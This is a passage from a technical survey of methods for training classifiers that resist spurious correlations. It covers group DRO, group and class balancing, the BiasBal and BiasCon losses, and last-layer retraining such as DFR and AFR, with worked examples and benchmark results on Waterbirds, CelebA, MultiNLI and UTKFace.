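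Kuang and colleagues plot CelebA as a dataset that resembles the constructed benchmarks, but they use heavy makeup as the label, for which both genders are biased values. Their plot is therefore weak evidence about the hair task.

Kuang and colleagues explain why natural datasets rarely have high prevalence. They prove that, with two labels and two attribute values, both values can be strongly biased only if the attribute and the label divide the data in similar proportions. In CelebA, 58% of the people are women but only 15% are blond. Even if every blond person were a woman, only 26% of the women would be blond, so being a woman cannot be a strong sign of blond hair. The proportions are similar in Waterbirds, where 26% of all the birds are on water and 23% are waterbirds. Hong and Yang made them similar in CelebA too by removing images, which left 27% women and 26% blond people.

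Matching proportions are still not enough if they are very uneven. UTKFace with age as the attribute is 79% adult and 86% male. Being an adult has a magnitude of only 0.19, because most people in the dataset are male anyway, while being a child has a magnitude of 0.49. At a threshold of 0.2, the prevalence would drop from 100% to 21%.

The typology has no fixed boundary between low and high magnitude. One of Kuang and colleagues' "low" examples has ten digits and ten colours, and each colour predicts its digit half the time. Its magnitude under their formula is 0.37, close to the 0.43 for land in Waterbirds. Differences in prevalence, such as 7% versus 100%, are a firmer basis for comparing these datasets.

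### What the counts predict

Class balancing gives every label the same total weight in training and needs no group labels. In CelebA, it would lower both thresholds by a factor of 5.7, from 48 to 8.4 for men and from 3.1 to 0.55 for women, which should help blond men a great deal. The odds ratio would stay at 15, because reweighting a whole class multiplies the odds for both genders by the same factor. Gender would also become useful by itself, with an attribute-only accuracy of 71% against 50% for a constant guess. Class balancing should thus raise worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but treating men and women differently would still lower the network's training loss. Giving all four groups equal weight would remove that advantage by lowering the odds ratio to 1.

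Discarding data to balance the classes cannot make a difference on MultiNLI, which Hill and colleagues note is the only one of their four benchmarks with balanced classes from the start. Making its three classes exactly equal would remove 309 of the 206,175 training pairs, and any change in accuracy would be noise.

In Waterbirds, reweighting the classes would lower the evidence needed to recognise a waterbird on land from 62:1 to 19:1, but raise the evidence needed for a landbird on water from 6:1 to 19:1. Discarding landbirds until the classes are equal would also leave only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. In UTKFace, class balancing should help adult women but hurt boys when age is the attribute. It should make little difference when race is the attribute, because the genders are already nearly balanced.

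Another prediction is that methods that try to find misaligned examples by looking for large losses work only if the attribute causes a large part of the network's errors. A rule that uses only the background makes 240 errors on the Waterbirds training set, all on misaligned birds. The best rule based on negation makes 127,641 errors on MultiNLI, but only 3,513 of them, or 2.8%, involve a misleading negation word.

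Real networks also use the rest of the sentence, but Sagawa and colleagues' test results for ordinary training lead to a similar conclusion. BERT misclassified 17.5% of all pairs and at most 34.3% of the pairs in any group. Entailed and neutral pairs with negation make up 1.6% of the test set, so they account for at most about 3% of the errors. In CelebA, by contrast, blond men are 0.9% of the test images but would account for about 10% of the errors, assuming they are the worst group. A method that collects BERT's mistakes on MultiNLI should therefore find mostly sentences that are difficult or mislabelled for other reasons.

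Kuang and colleagues found the expected pattern when they tested Nam and colleagues' method on coloured digits. The method raised average accuracy on a balanced test set from 53.4% to 64.6% when all ten colours predicted a digit, but lowered it from 89.8% to 63.3% when only one colour did. Their explanation is that most images in the second case were neutral, so the deliberately biased network that sets the method's weights learned to recognise digits from them. Its losses on these images were then low, so the method gave little weight to the best examples to learn from.

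## Training with known groups: reweighting, group DRO and contrastive losses

When every training example has a group label, the simplest way to keep large groups from dominating training is to reweight the groups. Group DRO adjusts the weights during training so that the groups with the highest loss count most. BiasBal and BiasCon instead build the spurious attribute into the loss function. All of these methods need the attribute only during training.

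### Giving every group the same weight

*Upweighting* multiplies the loss of each example by a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, so that all groups have the same total weight. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Sampling training examples equally often from all groups has the same effect on average. Sagawa and colleagues used sampling because earlier research had found it more effective.

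*Subsampling* discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. It keeps 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA and 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs in MultiNLI, less than 5% in each case.

Both methods lower the odds ratio between attribute and label to 1, so the attribute alone no longer helps to predict the label. With upweighting, the network trains repeatedly on the same few rare examples and may memorize them instead of learning what they have in common. Subsampling avoids this repetition but discards most of the data.

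### How group DRO works

Groups with equal weight can still differ in accuracy, because some are harder than others. Group DRO therefore minimizes the loss of the worst group:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ), where L_g(θ) = (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g. If the worst group has a low loss, any mixture of the groups does too, which is why the method is called "distributionally robust". The guarantee does not cover changes within a group. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), most existing methods lost worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species within the minority group changed.

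An earlier algorithm picked out the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable. They introduced group weights q_g, which are never negative and add up to 1, and rewrote the problem as

min_θ max_q Σ q_g L_g(θ).

The best choice of q puts all the weight on the worst group, so the solution is the same as before, but the weights can now change gradually. Each training step has two parts:

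1. Multiply each weight q_g by exp(η L_g), where η is a step size, then divide all the weights by their sum.
2. Change the network's parameters θ to reduce the weighted loss Σ q_g L_g.

In practice, L_g is the average loss of group g in the current batch. The table shows two steps with invented losses for the cows and camels, using η = 0.5.

| Group | Initial weight | First loss | Weight after step 1 | Second loss | Weight after step 2 |
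|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Cows on sand | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.41 | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| Camels on grass | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| Camels on sand | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.11 |

In the first step, the weight for cows on sand is 0.25 × exp(0.5 × 2.0) = 0.68, and dividing by the sum of the weights, 1.66, gives 0.41. The network then trains with these weights, and the loss on cows on sand falls from 2.0 to 1.0. The highest loss is now 1.4, for camels on grass. Cows on sand still have the largest weight after the second step, because the weights depend on all past losses. If the losses stayed the same, the two weights would be equal after one more step, and camels on grass would have the larger weight after that.

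The same change in the network would raise the average loss under ERM from 0.17 to 0.30, because ERM keeps the original group proportions and the network does slightly worse on the two large groups.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the error of this procedure after T steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. The proof does not apply to neural networks, because their losses are not convex. The procedure takes less than 5% more time per epoch than ordinary training.

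### Why group DRO needs regularization

Sagawa and colleagues tested ERM and group DRO in 2019 with a pretrained ResNet-50 on the image datasets and BERT on MultiNLI. They first trained the networks for many epochs (300 on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI). They then used regularization to stop the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, with either a strong penalty on large weights or early stopping, after one epoch for images and three for text. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

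| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

After full training, group DRO was no better than ERM on CelebA and barely better on MultiNLI. Both methods had fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. A network with near-zero loss on every example nearly minimises both the average loss used by ERM and the worst-group loss used by group DRO. Changing the group weights then has little effect, because they multiply gradients that are almost zero. Both methods fail on new examples from the rare groups, which neither training objective includes.

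Waterbirds is a partial exception. Sagawa and colleagues say that fully trained group DRO does not improve on ERM, but their figures show a 17-point gain on this dataset. Many networks can fit the same training set, and the group weights may influence which one training reaches before the losses vanish.

Regularization limits how many exceptions a network can memorize, so fitting one group better can mean fitting another worse. ERM minimizes the average loss, and a group with 1% of the data contributes little to it. This is why regularization made ERM worse on the image datasets. With the strong weight penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst *training* group correctly, while group DRO reached 97.5%.

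Sagawa and colleagues tried seven weight penalties from 0.01 to 10 on BERT, and worst-group accuracy stayed the same or fell. They don't explain why, but the penalty may damage what BERT learned in pretraining. AdamW, the optimizer they used, normally applies such a penalty by shrinking the weights towards zero at each step. With their learning rate and 20 epochs of training, a penalty of 0.1 would shrink the weights by about 12% if nothing counteracted it, and a penalty of 1 by about 72%. Weak penalties may leave BERT able to fit every training example, and strong ones may erase useful knowledge. A ResNet probably tolerates shrinkage better because it rescales the output of nearly every layer. BERT did benefit from early stopping, so it also seems to need regularization, but of a different kind.

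### Allowing for the size of each group

Even a regularized network generalizes less well from a small group than from a large one. On Waterbirds, with group DRO and a strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated with a *group adjustment*, which adds C/√n_g to each group's loss when deciding which group is worst, where n_g is the group's size. They chose C by validation accuracy.

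The best value on Waterbirds was C = 2. This adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training continues to favour the waterbirds after their training loss has fallen below that of the landbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387 images, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. Sagawa and colleagues did not try the adjustment on MultiNLI, where it would probably have mattered less because the same C would add just 0.05 to the smallest group's loss.

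### Fixed weights against adaptive weights

Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with upweighting. They tuned the number of epochs for every method, along with the weight penalty for the image networks, and chose each model by its worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with the standard error in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
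| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

On the image datasets, upweighting provides most of the gain over ERM, and group DRO leads upweighting by at most about two standard errors. On MultiNLI, group DRO leads upweighting by 12.9 points, or about six standard errors. Upweighting scored 1.6 points below ERM there, but that difference is within the margin of error, so it is safer to conclude only that upweighting did not help.

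Sagawa and colleagues suggest that upweighting overemphasizes the rare groups on MultiNLI. If an epoch consists of 206,175 draws spread equally over the six groups, each entailment with a negation word appears about 23 times, while each entailment without one appears about once every two epochs. BERT can easily memorize the rare pairs, and it trains less on the rest.

However, repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because the version of group DRO that Sagawa and colleagues analyse also samples equally from all groups. The main difference is that group DRO can reduce a group's weight once the network fits that group. Under upweighting, contradictions with a negation word keep a sixth of the weight throughout training, even though the negation word indicates the correct label for all of them.

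There is also a theoretical reason why no fixed weights may be good enough. For convex losses, some choice of weights always gives the group DRO solution, but Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex example where none does. The example has two data points and three candidate solutions. One is a compromise, with a loss of at most 0.6 on both points, while each of the others does very well on one point and has a loss of 1.0 on the other. Minimising any weighted average of the losses gives one of the lopsided solutions, whereas group DRO gives the compromise. The example shows that the two methods can differ, though not that this happened on MultiNLI.

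### Simple balancing with more tuning

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger hyperparameter search. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations, ran each five times, and selected the best by worst-group validation accuracy. They balanced either the groups or only the classes. Balancing only the classes requires no group labels for training. The table gives the average worst-group test accuracy over five runs.

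| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 |
| Class subsampling | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 |
| Class upweighting | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 |
| Group upweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 |

Simple balancing matches group DRO, within the variation between runs, on the image datasets and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that the network must classify as toxic or not. Averaged over these three datasets, group subsampling scored 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Group subsampling was also faster, taking a median of 5 minutes per epoch across the four benchmarks, compared with 39 for group DRO.

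Class subsampling removes hardly any pairs from MultiNLI, because the classes are already balanced, yet its worst-group accuracy was 2.7 points below ERM's. That gap gives an indication of the noise, so the leads over ERM of 1.3 points for group subsampling and 2.0 points for group upweighting could also be noise. Group DRO's lead of 10.4 points is too large to be noise, and its score of 78.0% is almost the same as the 77.7% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported.

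Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too drastic for a cue as rare as negation. BERT still needs to learn everything else about inference, and balancing leaves it less varied data to learn from. Subsampling discards more than 95% of the pairs. Upweighting keeps them all, but training of the best upweighted network stopped after two epochs, before it had seen many of the common pairs. This explanation is plausible but untested. Training BERT on 9,126 random pairs in the original proportions would test it directly, by separating the effect of losing data from the effect of balancing it.

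### Where the gains come from

ERM scored 85.5% on Waterbirds in this comparison, against 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' tuned version. Much of the difference probably comes from the larger search, which used group labels to choose among many more networks. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO, averaged over their four datasets. Training with group labels made a smaller difference, with group DRO leading ERM by an average of 7 points when both were chosen using group labels. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

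They also confirmed that upweighting depends on regularization. Without early stopping or a strong weight penalty, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group upweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for group subsampling. Linear classifiers suggest a possible explanation. If a straight boundary can separate two classes, unregularized logistic regression converges to the one with the widest margin, whatever positive weights the examples have. Deleting examples can move this boundary, because the deleted examples may be the ones closest to it. Large neural networks are not linear, but they can usually separate their training data too.

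### Balancing classes in different ways

Several ways of balancing classes are equivalent on average but give different results in practice. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced classes by subsampling, by drawing from the smaller class more often, or by giving it more weight in the loss. They trained networks without early stopping, until the networks had almost completely fitted the data.

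On CelebA, subsampling helped because it preserved every blond man while removing people from the larger class. The other two techniques helped at first, but worst-group accuracy then collapsed to about the level of unbalanced training, probably because the network memorized the blond men. On Waterbirds, subsampling hurt because it also removed most of the landbirds on water, as the group counts suggested it would. These differences don't show up in average accuracy, which Hill and colleagues found to be nearly identical for all the class-balancing methods on both datasets.

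On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues got their best result, 81.1%, by discarding landbirds until the classes had a ratio of two to one, then drawing from the smaller class more often to make up the remaining difference. Drawing more often without discarding anything reached 79.9%. On CelebA, plain subsampling remained the best at 74.1%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues advise against class subsampling, but they stopped training at the best epoch, which keeps the alternatives from collapsing.

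LaBonte and colleagues left MultiNLI, whose classes are balanced, out of this comparison and used it to study network size instead. Among BERT models with 4 to 109 million parameters, the larger ones had much higher worst-group accuracy. No size of BERT reached 100% training accuracy on MultiNLI, and LaBonte and colleagues found the largest gains from size, up to 40 points, in networks that had not fully fitted their training data. Some of the low accuracy on rare groups may therefore reflect a general weakness at the task.

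They also measured how widely the network's features spread in their most variable direction for each group. Within each class, the rare group's features nearly always spread at least as widely as the common group's, on MultiNLI as well as the image datasets. Balancing classes does not remove this difference. A wider spread could make a group harder to classify from few examples, but the measurement shows only an association.

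### BiasBal: correcting for label frequencies

Hong and Yang developed two losses that use the attribute in other ways. Their *bias-balanced* loss, or BiasBal, applies the correction for label frequencies described earlier. Let s_y be the network's score for label y, and let p(y|a) be the share of that label among training examples with attribute value a. The loss for an example with correct label y is

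−log [ p(y|a) exp(s_y) / Σ_y′ p(y′|a) exp(s_y′) ].

Without the factors p(y|a), this is the ordinary classification loss. In UTKFace with age as the attribute, women make up 1.6% of the adults. If the network gives "male" and "female" equal scores for a photograph of an adult, the ordinary loss is 0.69 regardless of the person's gender, but BiasBal gives 4.1 for a woman and 0.02 for a man. The formula already accounts for most adults being men, so the network gains nothing by adding that fact to its scores and can improve only by using other evidence in the photograph. At test time, the network uses the scores alone.

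BiasBal uses each photograph equally often, so it avoids the heavy repetition of upweighting. It may still need regularization, because a network that memorizes the training set can make its scores so large that the correction no longer matters and the loss vanishes, as it does under group DRO. Hong and Yang trained for at most 40 epochs on the face datasets and kept the model from the epoch with the best unbiased validation accuracy.

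### BiasCon: pulling groups together

The *bias-contrastive* loss, or BiasCon, acts on the network's features, the vector z that it computes for each image just before the final layer. Its aim is to give images with the same label but different attribute values similar features. Hong and Yang make two altered copies of each of N images, for example by flipping them or changing their colours, and rescale every feature vector to length one. The loss is

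−(1/2N) Σᵢ (1/|J(i)|) Σ_{j∈J(i)} log [ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(zᵢ·zₖ/τ) ].

J(i) contains the images with the same label as image i but a different attribute value. The product zᵢ·zⱼ measures how similar two images' features are, and τ, set to 0.07, controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in this similarity.

When the label is gender and the attribute is age, the partners in J(i) for a photograph of a boy are adult men. If the rest of the batch is one man, another boy and a girl, with similarities to the photograph of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the loss for the photograph is 5.9. If only the similarity to the man changes, rising to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.8.

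The other boy is not in J(i), so the loss also pushes the two boys' features apart, although they have the same label. Hong and Yang therefore combine BiasCon with an ordinary classification loss, which trains the network to classify both as male. On coloured digits with a correlation of 99.9%, training with both losses at once reached 94.5%, compared with 85.4% when they trained the features with BiasCon first and the final layer afterwards.

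BiasCon also needs enough images from the rare groups in each batch. The CelebA makeup task has 306 women with heavy makeup for every man with it. Hong and Yang draw the rare images more often, but cap the ratio at 50 to 1 in this task to limit repetition.

### Results on faces

Hong and Yang compared their losses with three earlier methods that use the attribute during training. Learning Not to Learn trains the features to contain as little information about the attribute as possible. EnD pushes apart the features of images with the same attribute value and pulls together those of images with the same label. Domain-independent training uses a separate final layer for each attribute value and combines the layers' outputs. The table shows unbiased accuracy in per cent.

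| Method | CelebA, hair (reduced) | CelebA, makeup | UTKFace, race | UTKFace, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.0 | 76.0 | 87.4 | 72.3 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 80.1 | 76.4 | 87.3 | 72.9 |
| EnD | 86.9 | 74.8 | 88.4 | 73.2 |
| Domain-independent | 90.9 | 74.3 | 88.9 | 75.6 |
| BiasCon | 90.0 | 77.5 | 90.3 | 75.7 |
| BiasBal | 91.1 | 76.0 | 90.4 | 78.8 |
| BiasCon and BiasBal | 91.4 | 78.6 | 91.0 | 79.1 |

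The clearest advantage over earlier methods is on UTKFace with age as the attribute. For hair colour, domain-independent training does almost as well, and the makeup results depend on very few men. BiasBal alone achieves most of the gain on the other three tasks. Adding BiasCon raises unbiased accuracy on these tasks by 0.3 to 0.6 points. BiasCon took 1.4 to 1.8 times as long to train as BiasBal.

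On UTKFace with age, Hong and Yang's BiasBal loss raised accuracy on the misaligned faces from 46.5% to 76.7%. If unbiased accuracy gives aligned and misaligned faces equal weight, accuracy on the aligned faces must have fallen from about 98% to 81%. Some drop is to be expected, since a network that labels adults as men gets nearly all the aligned adults right without using other evidence, but this drop is substantial for anyone whose data resemble the training set. Hong and Yang write that their losses do not hurt accuracy on the aligned images because unbiased accuracy rises, but unbiased accuracy can rise even when accuracy on the aligned images falls.

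The comparison also omits upweighting and group DRO, so it does not establish whether BiasBal is better than the simplest methods. Scores from other papers cannot replace the missing results. Nam and colleagues reported 64.9% for group DRO on the makeup task, but Hong and Yang's ordinary network reached 76.0% on the same task, so differences in set-up must affect the scores more than the choice of method does.

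Neither Sagawa and colleagues nor Hong and Yang tested group DRO on UTKFace. The age version could be difficult for this method. If small photographs of boys and girls look alike, the loss on those images will stay high whatever the network learns, and group DRO will keep shifting weight to the children even if adult women would benefit more from the extra weight.

### BiasBal's counterpart for text

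Hong and Yang tested their losses only on images, but the BiasBal formula is not specific to images. It has the same form as a product of experts in which the cue-only model is a table of label frequencies. On MultiNLI, the three labels are almost equally common among pairs without a negation word, so BiasBal would hardly change the loss for 93% of the data. For pairs with a negation word, it would make the network learn much more from entailed and neutral examples. This seems better suited to a rare cue than balancing all six groups, though this is a prediction.

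### Recent results and the effect of wrong labels

Newer methods with full group labels have barely improved on group DRO for images. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, report these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6 | 47.7 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 89.3 |
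| LISA | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| PDE | 90.3 | 91.0 |

LISA trains on blends of examples from different groups, and PDE starts with a balanced subset and gradually adds the remaining data. The largest lead over group DRO is 1.7 points, and group DRO's score on CelebA varies by 1.3 points. Jo and colleagues' method reached 90.9% and 90.4% using group labels only for the validation data.

Recent comparisons do not always rerun group DRO, so matching scores in different papers are not always independent confirmation. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) takes all its group DRO scores from earlier papers. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists the same 91.4% for Waterbirds and 88.9% for CelebA that Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019. It also seems to have swapped two columns, since the MultiNLI scores from Sagawa and colleagues appear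 under CivilComments.

Jo and colleagues did test something new by flipping a random share of the training labels. The table shows group DRO's worst-group accuracy.

| Labels flipped | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6 | 89.3 |
| 10% | 72.9 | 66.9 |
| 20% | 54.3 | 59.5 |
| 30% | 52.2 | 54.8 |

Mislabelled examples tend to have a high loss, and group DRO gives more weight to groups with a high loss. The damage is worse if the groups are defined by the corrupted labels. Flipping 10% of the Waterbirds labels would add about 350 images of landbirds to the group labelled as waterbirds on land, while only about 50 real ones would keep their label, so seven in eight images in the group that most needs extra weight would be mislabelled. With 30% of labels flipped, Jo and colleagues' method still reached 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA, but it used a correctly labelled validation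 set to guide its weights.

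## Retraining only the last layer

The methods in the previous section train the whole network to resist the spurious correlation, whereas last-layer retraining keeps an ordinary ERM network and replaces only its final linear layer. It assumes that a network trained on Waterbirds learns to represent the bird as well as the background, and misclassifies waterbirds on land because its last layer gives the background too much weight.

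Suppose one feature measures how much the bird looks like a waterbird and another measures how much the background looks like water. A waterbird on land might have the values 2 and −2. If the last layer gives the features weights of 0.5 and 1, the score is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 2 = −1, and the network misclassifies the bird as a landbird. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the same features give a score of 1.8 and the correct class.

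### Do ERM networks learn the intended feature?

Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, tested this assumption on CelebA. They trained a ResNet-18 with ERM that reached 94.6% average accuracy but 26.8% on the worst group. They then cut the hair out of 29,300 training photographs and placed it on a plain grey background. They froze the rest of the network and fitted a new last layer on 428 of these images, 107 from each group. Worst-group accuracy on the remaining images was 86.3%.

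A second network, trained on equal numbers of photographs from every group, reached 82.7% in the same test. The first network had therefore learned at least as much about hair from the imbalanced data. It also trained on far more photographs, since a balanced training set can contain at most 5,548.

This is good evidence that the features contain hair colour, but the hair came from photographs the network had already seen in training. Removing the face also removes most of the information about gender, so the experiment doesn't show that a linear layer can separate hair colour from gender in a complete portrait. Testing that requires retraining the last layer on ordinary photographs.

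### The DFR procedure

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced the method known as deep feature reweighting, or DFR. It has five steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Run held-out examples with known groups through the network and store their features, the values just before the last layer.
3. Discard examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest.
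4. Fit a new linear classifier to the stored features by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other random selections, average the resulting weights, and use them as the new last layer.

The original version penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values (an L1 penalty), which sets many of the weights to exactly zero. Some later versions penalize the sum of their squares (an L2 penalty) instead. Because the classifiers are linear, averaging their weights gives the same scores as averaging their outputs.

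DFR needs group labels only for the held-out data, and very little of that data remains after step 3. The table shows how much would remain if researchers used each standard validation set in full. Many researchers use half of the set and keep the other half to choose the penalty strength.

| Dataset | Smallest validation group | Balanced set | Features per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 133 | 532 | 2,048 |
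| CelebA | 182 | 728 | 2,048 |
| MultiNLI | 613 | 3,678 | 768 |

On the image datasets, the balanced set has fewer examples than features, so many linear classifiers could fit it perfectly, and the penalty determines which one results. MultiNLI has several examples per feature, so a shortage of retraining data is unlikely to explain why DFR does worse there.

The title of the 2022 paper claims that retraining the last layer is sufficient. This was striking at the time because the strongest methods trained the whole network with group labels. DFR has since become a standard baseline, and it still did well on Waterbirds with the newer networks that Zaazou and Thomas tested. It also worked on text, with the original paper reporting 70.1% worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, the collection of online comments, though MultiNLI has proved harder.

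### A rejected explanation: neural collapse

DFR balances the groups, so it unsurprisingly helps the rare ones. But LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-Layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, found that retraining could help even when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training data, which they called a "free lunch". Hill and colleagues tried to explain this result, but their first hypothesis was wrong.

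The hypothesis relied on *neural collapse*, in which long training moves the features of all training examples in a class towards the class average. Common groups would dominate that average, so the last layer would learn a boundary suited to them. Held-out examples do not collapse in this way, so retraining on them might lead to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. In some theoretical settings, that boundary is also the best one for the worst group.

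To measure collapse, Hill and colleagues used

NC₁ = (1/K) tr(Σ_A Σ_R⁺),

where K is the number of classes, Σ_A describes the spread of features within classes, Σ_R describes the spread between class averages, and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. The measure approaches zero as the classes collapse. Computing it exactly for a ResNet-50 would take 150 GiB of memory, so they devised an estimate using random vectors that needs about 2.3 MiB.

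NC₁ did not approach zero on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual training. Its values on training and held-out data were also within a factor of ten of each other. The rest of the hypothesis assumes that collapse occurs, so it does not apply to these results.

The claim about margins also held up poorly. The retrained layer had not converged to the widest-margin solution even after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin was a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with correlations of about 0.3 on Waterbirds, 0.5 on CelebA and 0.2 to 0.5 on MultiNLI. These correlations come from only three training runs and do not rule out a modest effect. The slow convergence is stronger evidence, because a solution that training does not reach cannot explain why retraining works.

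### Better-balanced data

Hill and colleagues then tested a simpler explanation, that retraining helps when the held-out data are better balanced than the training data. They set the ratio of the smaller group to the larger one within each class to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, separately for the original training and the retraining, and kept the amount of data in each stage constant. A ratio of 0.05 is close to that of the original Waterbirds, and retraining at 1.0 is equivalent to DFR. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ERM networks on the held-out data.

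Retraining clearly helped only when its data had a higher ratio than the original training data, and it hurt when the ratio was lower. The worst-group accuracy of a retrained network was close to that of an ERM network trained entirely at the retraining ratio. Average accuracy hardly changed. The image results were similar with a Swin Transformer, a newer architecture than the ResNet.

The evidence is stronger on some of the four datasets than on others. The table gives the correlation between the worst-group accuracies of ERM and retrained networks as the ratio varied, averaged over five settings.

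| Dataset | Smaller group in each class | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water, waterbirds on land | 0.93 |
| CivilComments | Non-toxic comments that mention an identity, toxic comments that do not | above 0.99 |
| CelebA | Men, for both hair colours | 0.74 |
| MultiNLI | Pairs with negation, for all three labels | 0.80 |

The middle column may explain the difference. On Waterbirds, raising the ratio weakens the link between bird and background until it disappears at 1.0, and the same happens with identity and toxicity on CivilComments. But on CelebA the smaller group consists of men in both classes, so using the same ratio for both means that gender no longer predicts hair colour at any ratio. Similarly, negation no longer predicts contradiction on MultiNLI. On these two datasets, changing the ratio only changes how common men or negation words are.

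This may also explain why worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain the fall by citing *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which found that the best balance for MultiNLI over-represents the large groups. At a ratio of 1.0, half of all hypotheses contain one of the four negation words, compared with 7% in the original training set. Moving from 0.05 to 1.0 does nothing further to remove the correlation, but it cuts the share of training pairs without negation from 95% to 50%.

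If that is right, it would be better to keep a rare cue such as negation rare and make it equally common under every label than to make the groups equal. A retraining method that uses no group labels could in principle beat DFR on MultiNLI by leaving the groups unequal, which qualifies Hill and colleagues' suggestion that DFR probably sets an upper limit for such methods.

### Balancing only the classes

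Class-balanced retraining follows the same steps as DFR but balances the classes instead of the groups, so it needs no group labels. On CelebA, it should help blond men for the same reason that class balancing during training does.

Hill and colleagues compared ERM with last-layer retraining, both without class balancing and with each of the three balancing techniques that LaBonte and colleagues had tested. The held-out data had the same group proportions as the training data. Without class balancing, retraining was either worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it on every dataset.

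Retraining the last layer with class balancing reached the accuracy of the best class-balanced ERM network, even when the starting network was poor. On CelebA, for example, giving blond people more weight throughout training leads to very low worst-group accuracy, as LaBonte and colleagues had found. Retraining the last layer recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests the features were still usable. Fitting a linear layer to fixed features also avoids the instability that harms the full network.

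This explains much of the earlier improvement from retraining. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers sampled the smaller class more often when training the original network. That worked poorly on CelebA, so retraining had plenty of room to improve the results. On Waterbirds, they retrained on part of the balanced validation set.

On MultiNLI, ERM had higher worst-group accuracy than every retrained network in this test. The classes in this dataset are already balanced, so class balancing has nothing to correct. ERM could also train all its layers on the extra held-out pairs, about 41,000 of them, whereas retraining used them only for the last layer. The result is little evidence about DFR, which would also have balanced the groups. In a separate comparison, Hill and colleagues report that group-balanced retraining consistently improved on class-balanced ERM across their datasets.

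### AFR: more weight for poor predictions

*Automatic feature reweighting*, or AFR, tries to get closer to group balance without group labels. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues introduced it in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023). It retrains the last layer on held-out data with the same proportions as the training set, but gives each example i the weight

ωᵢ = β_{yᵢ} exp(−γ p̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ β_{yⱼ} exp(−γ p̂ⱼ).

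Here p̂ᵢ is the probability the ERM network gave to the correct label, and β_y is one divided by the number of held-out examples with label y. γ controls how strongly the weights favour examples the network predicted poorly. If γ is 0, only β_y remains and AFR becomes class-balanced retraining.

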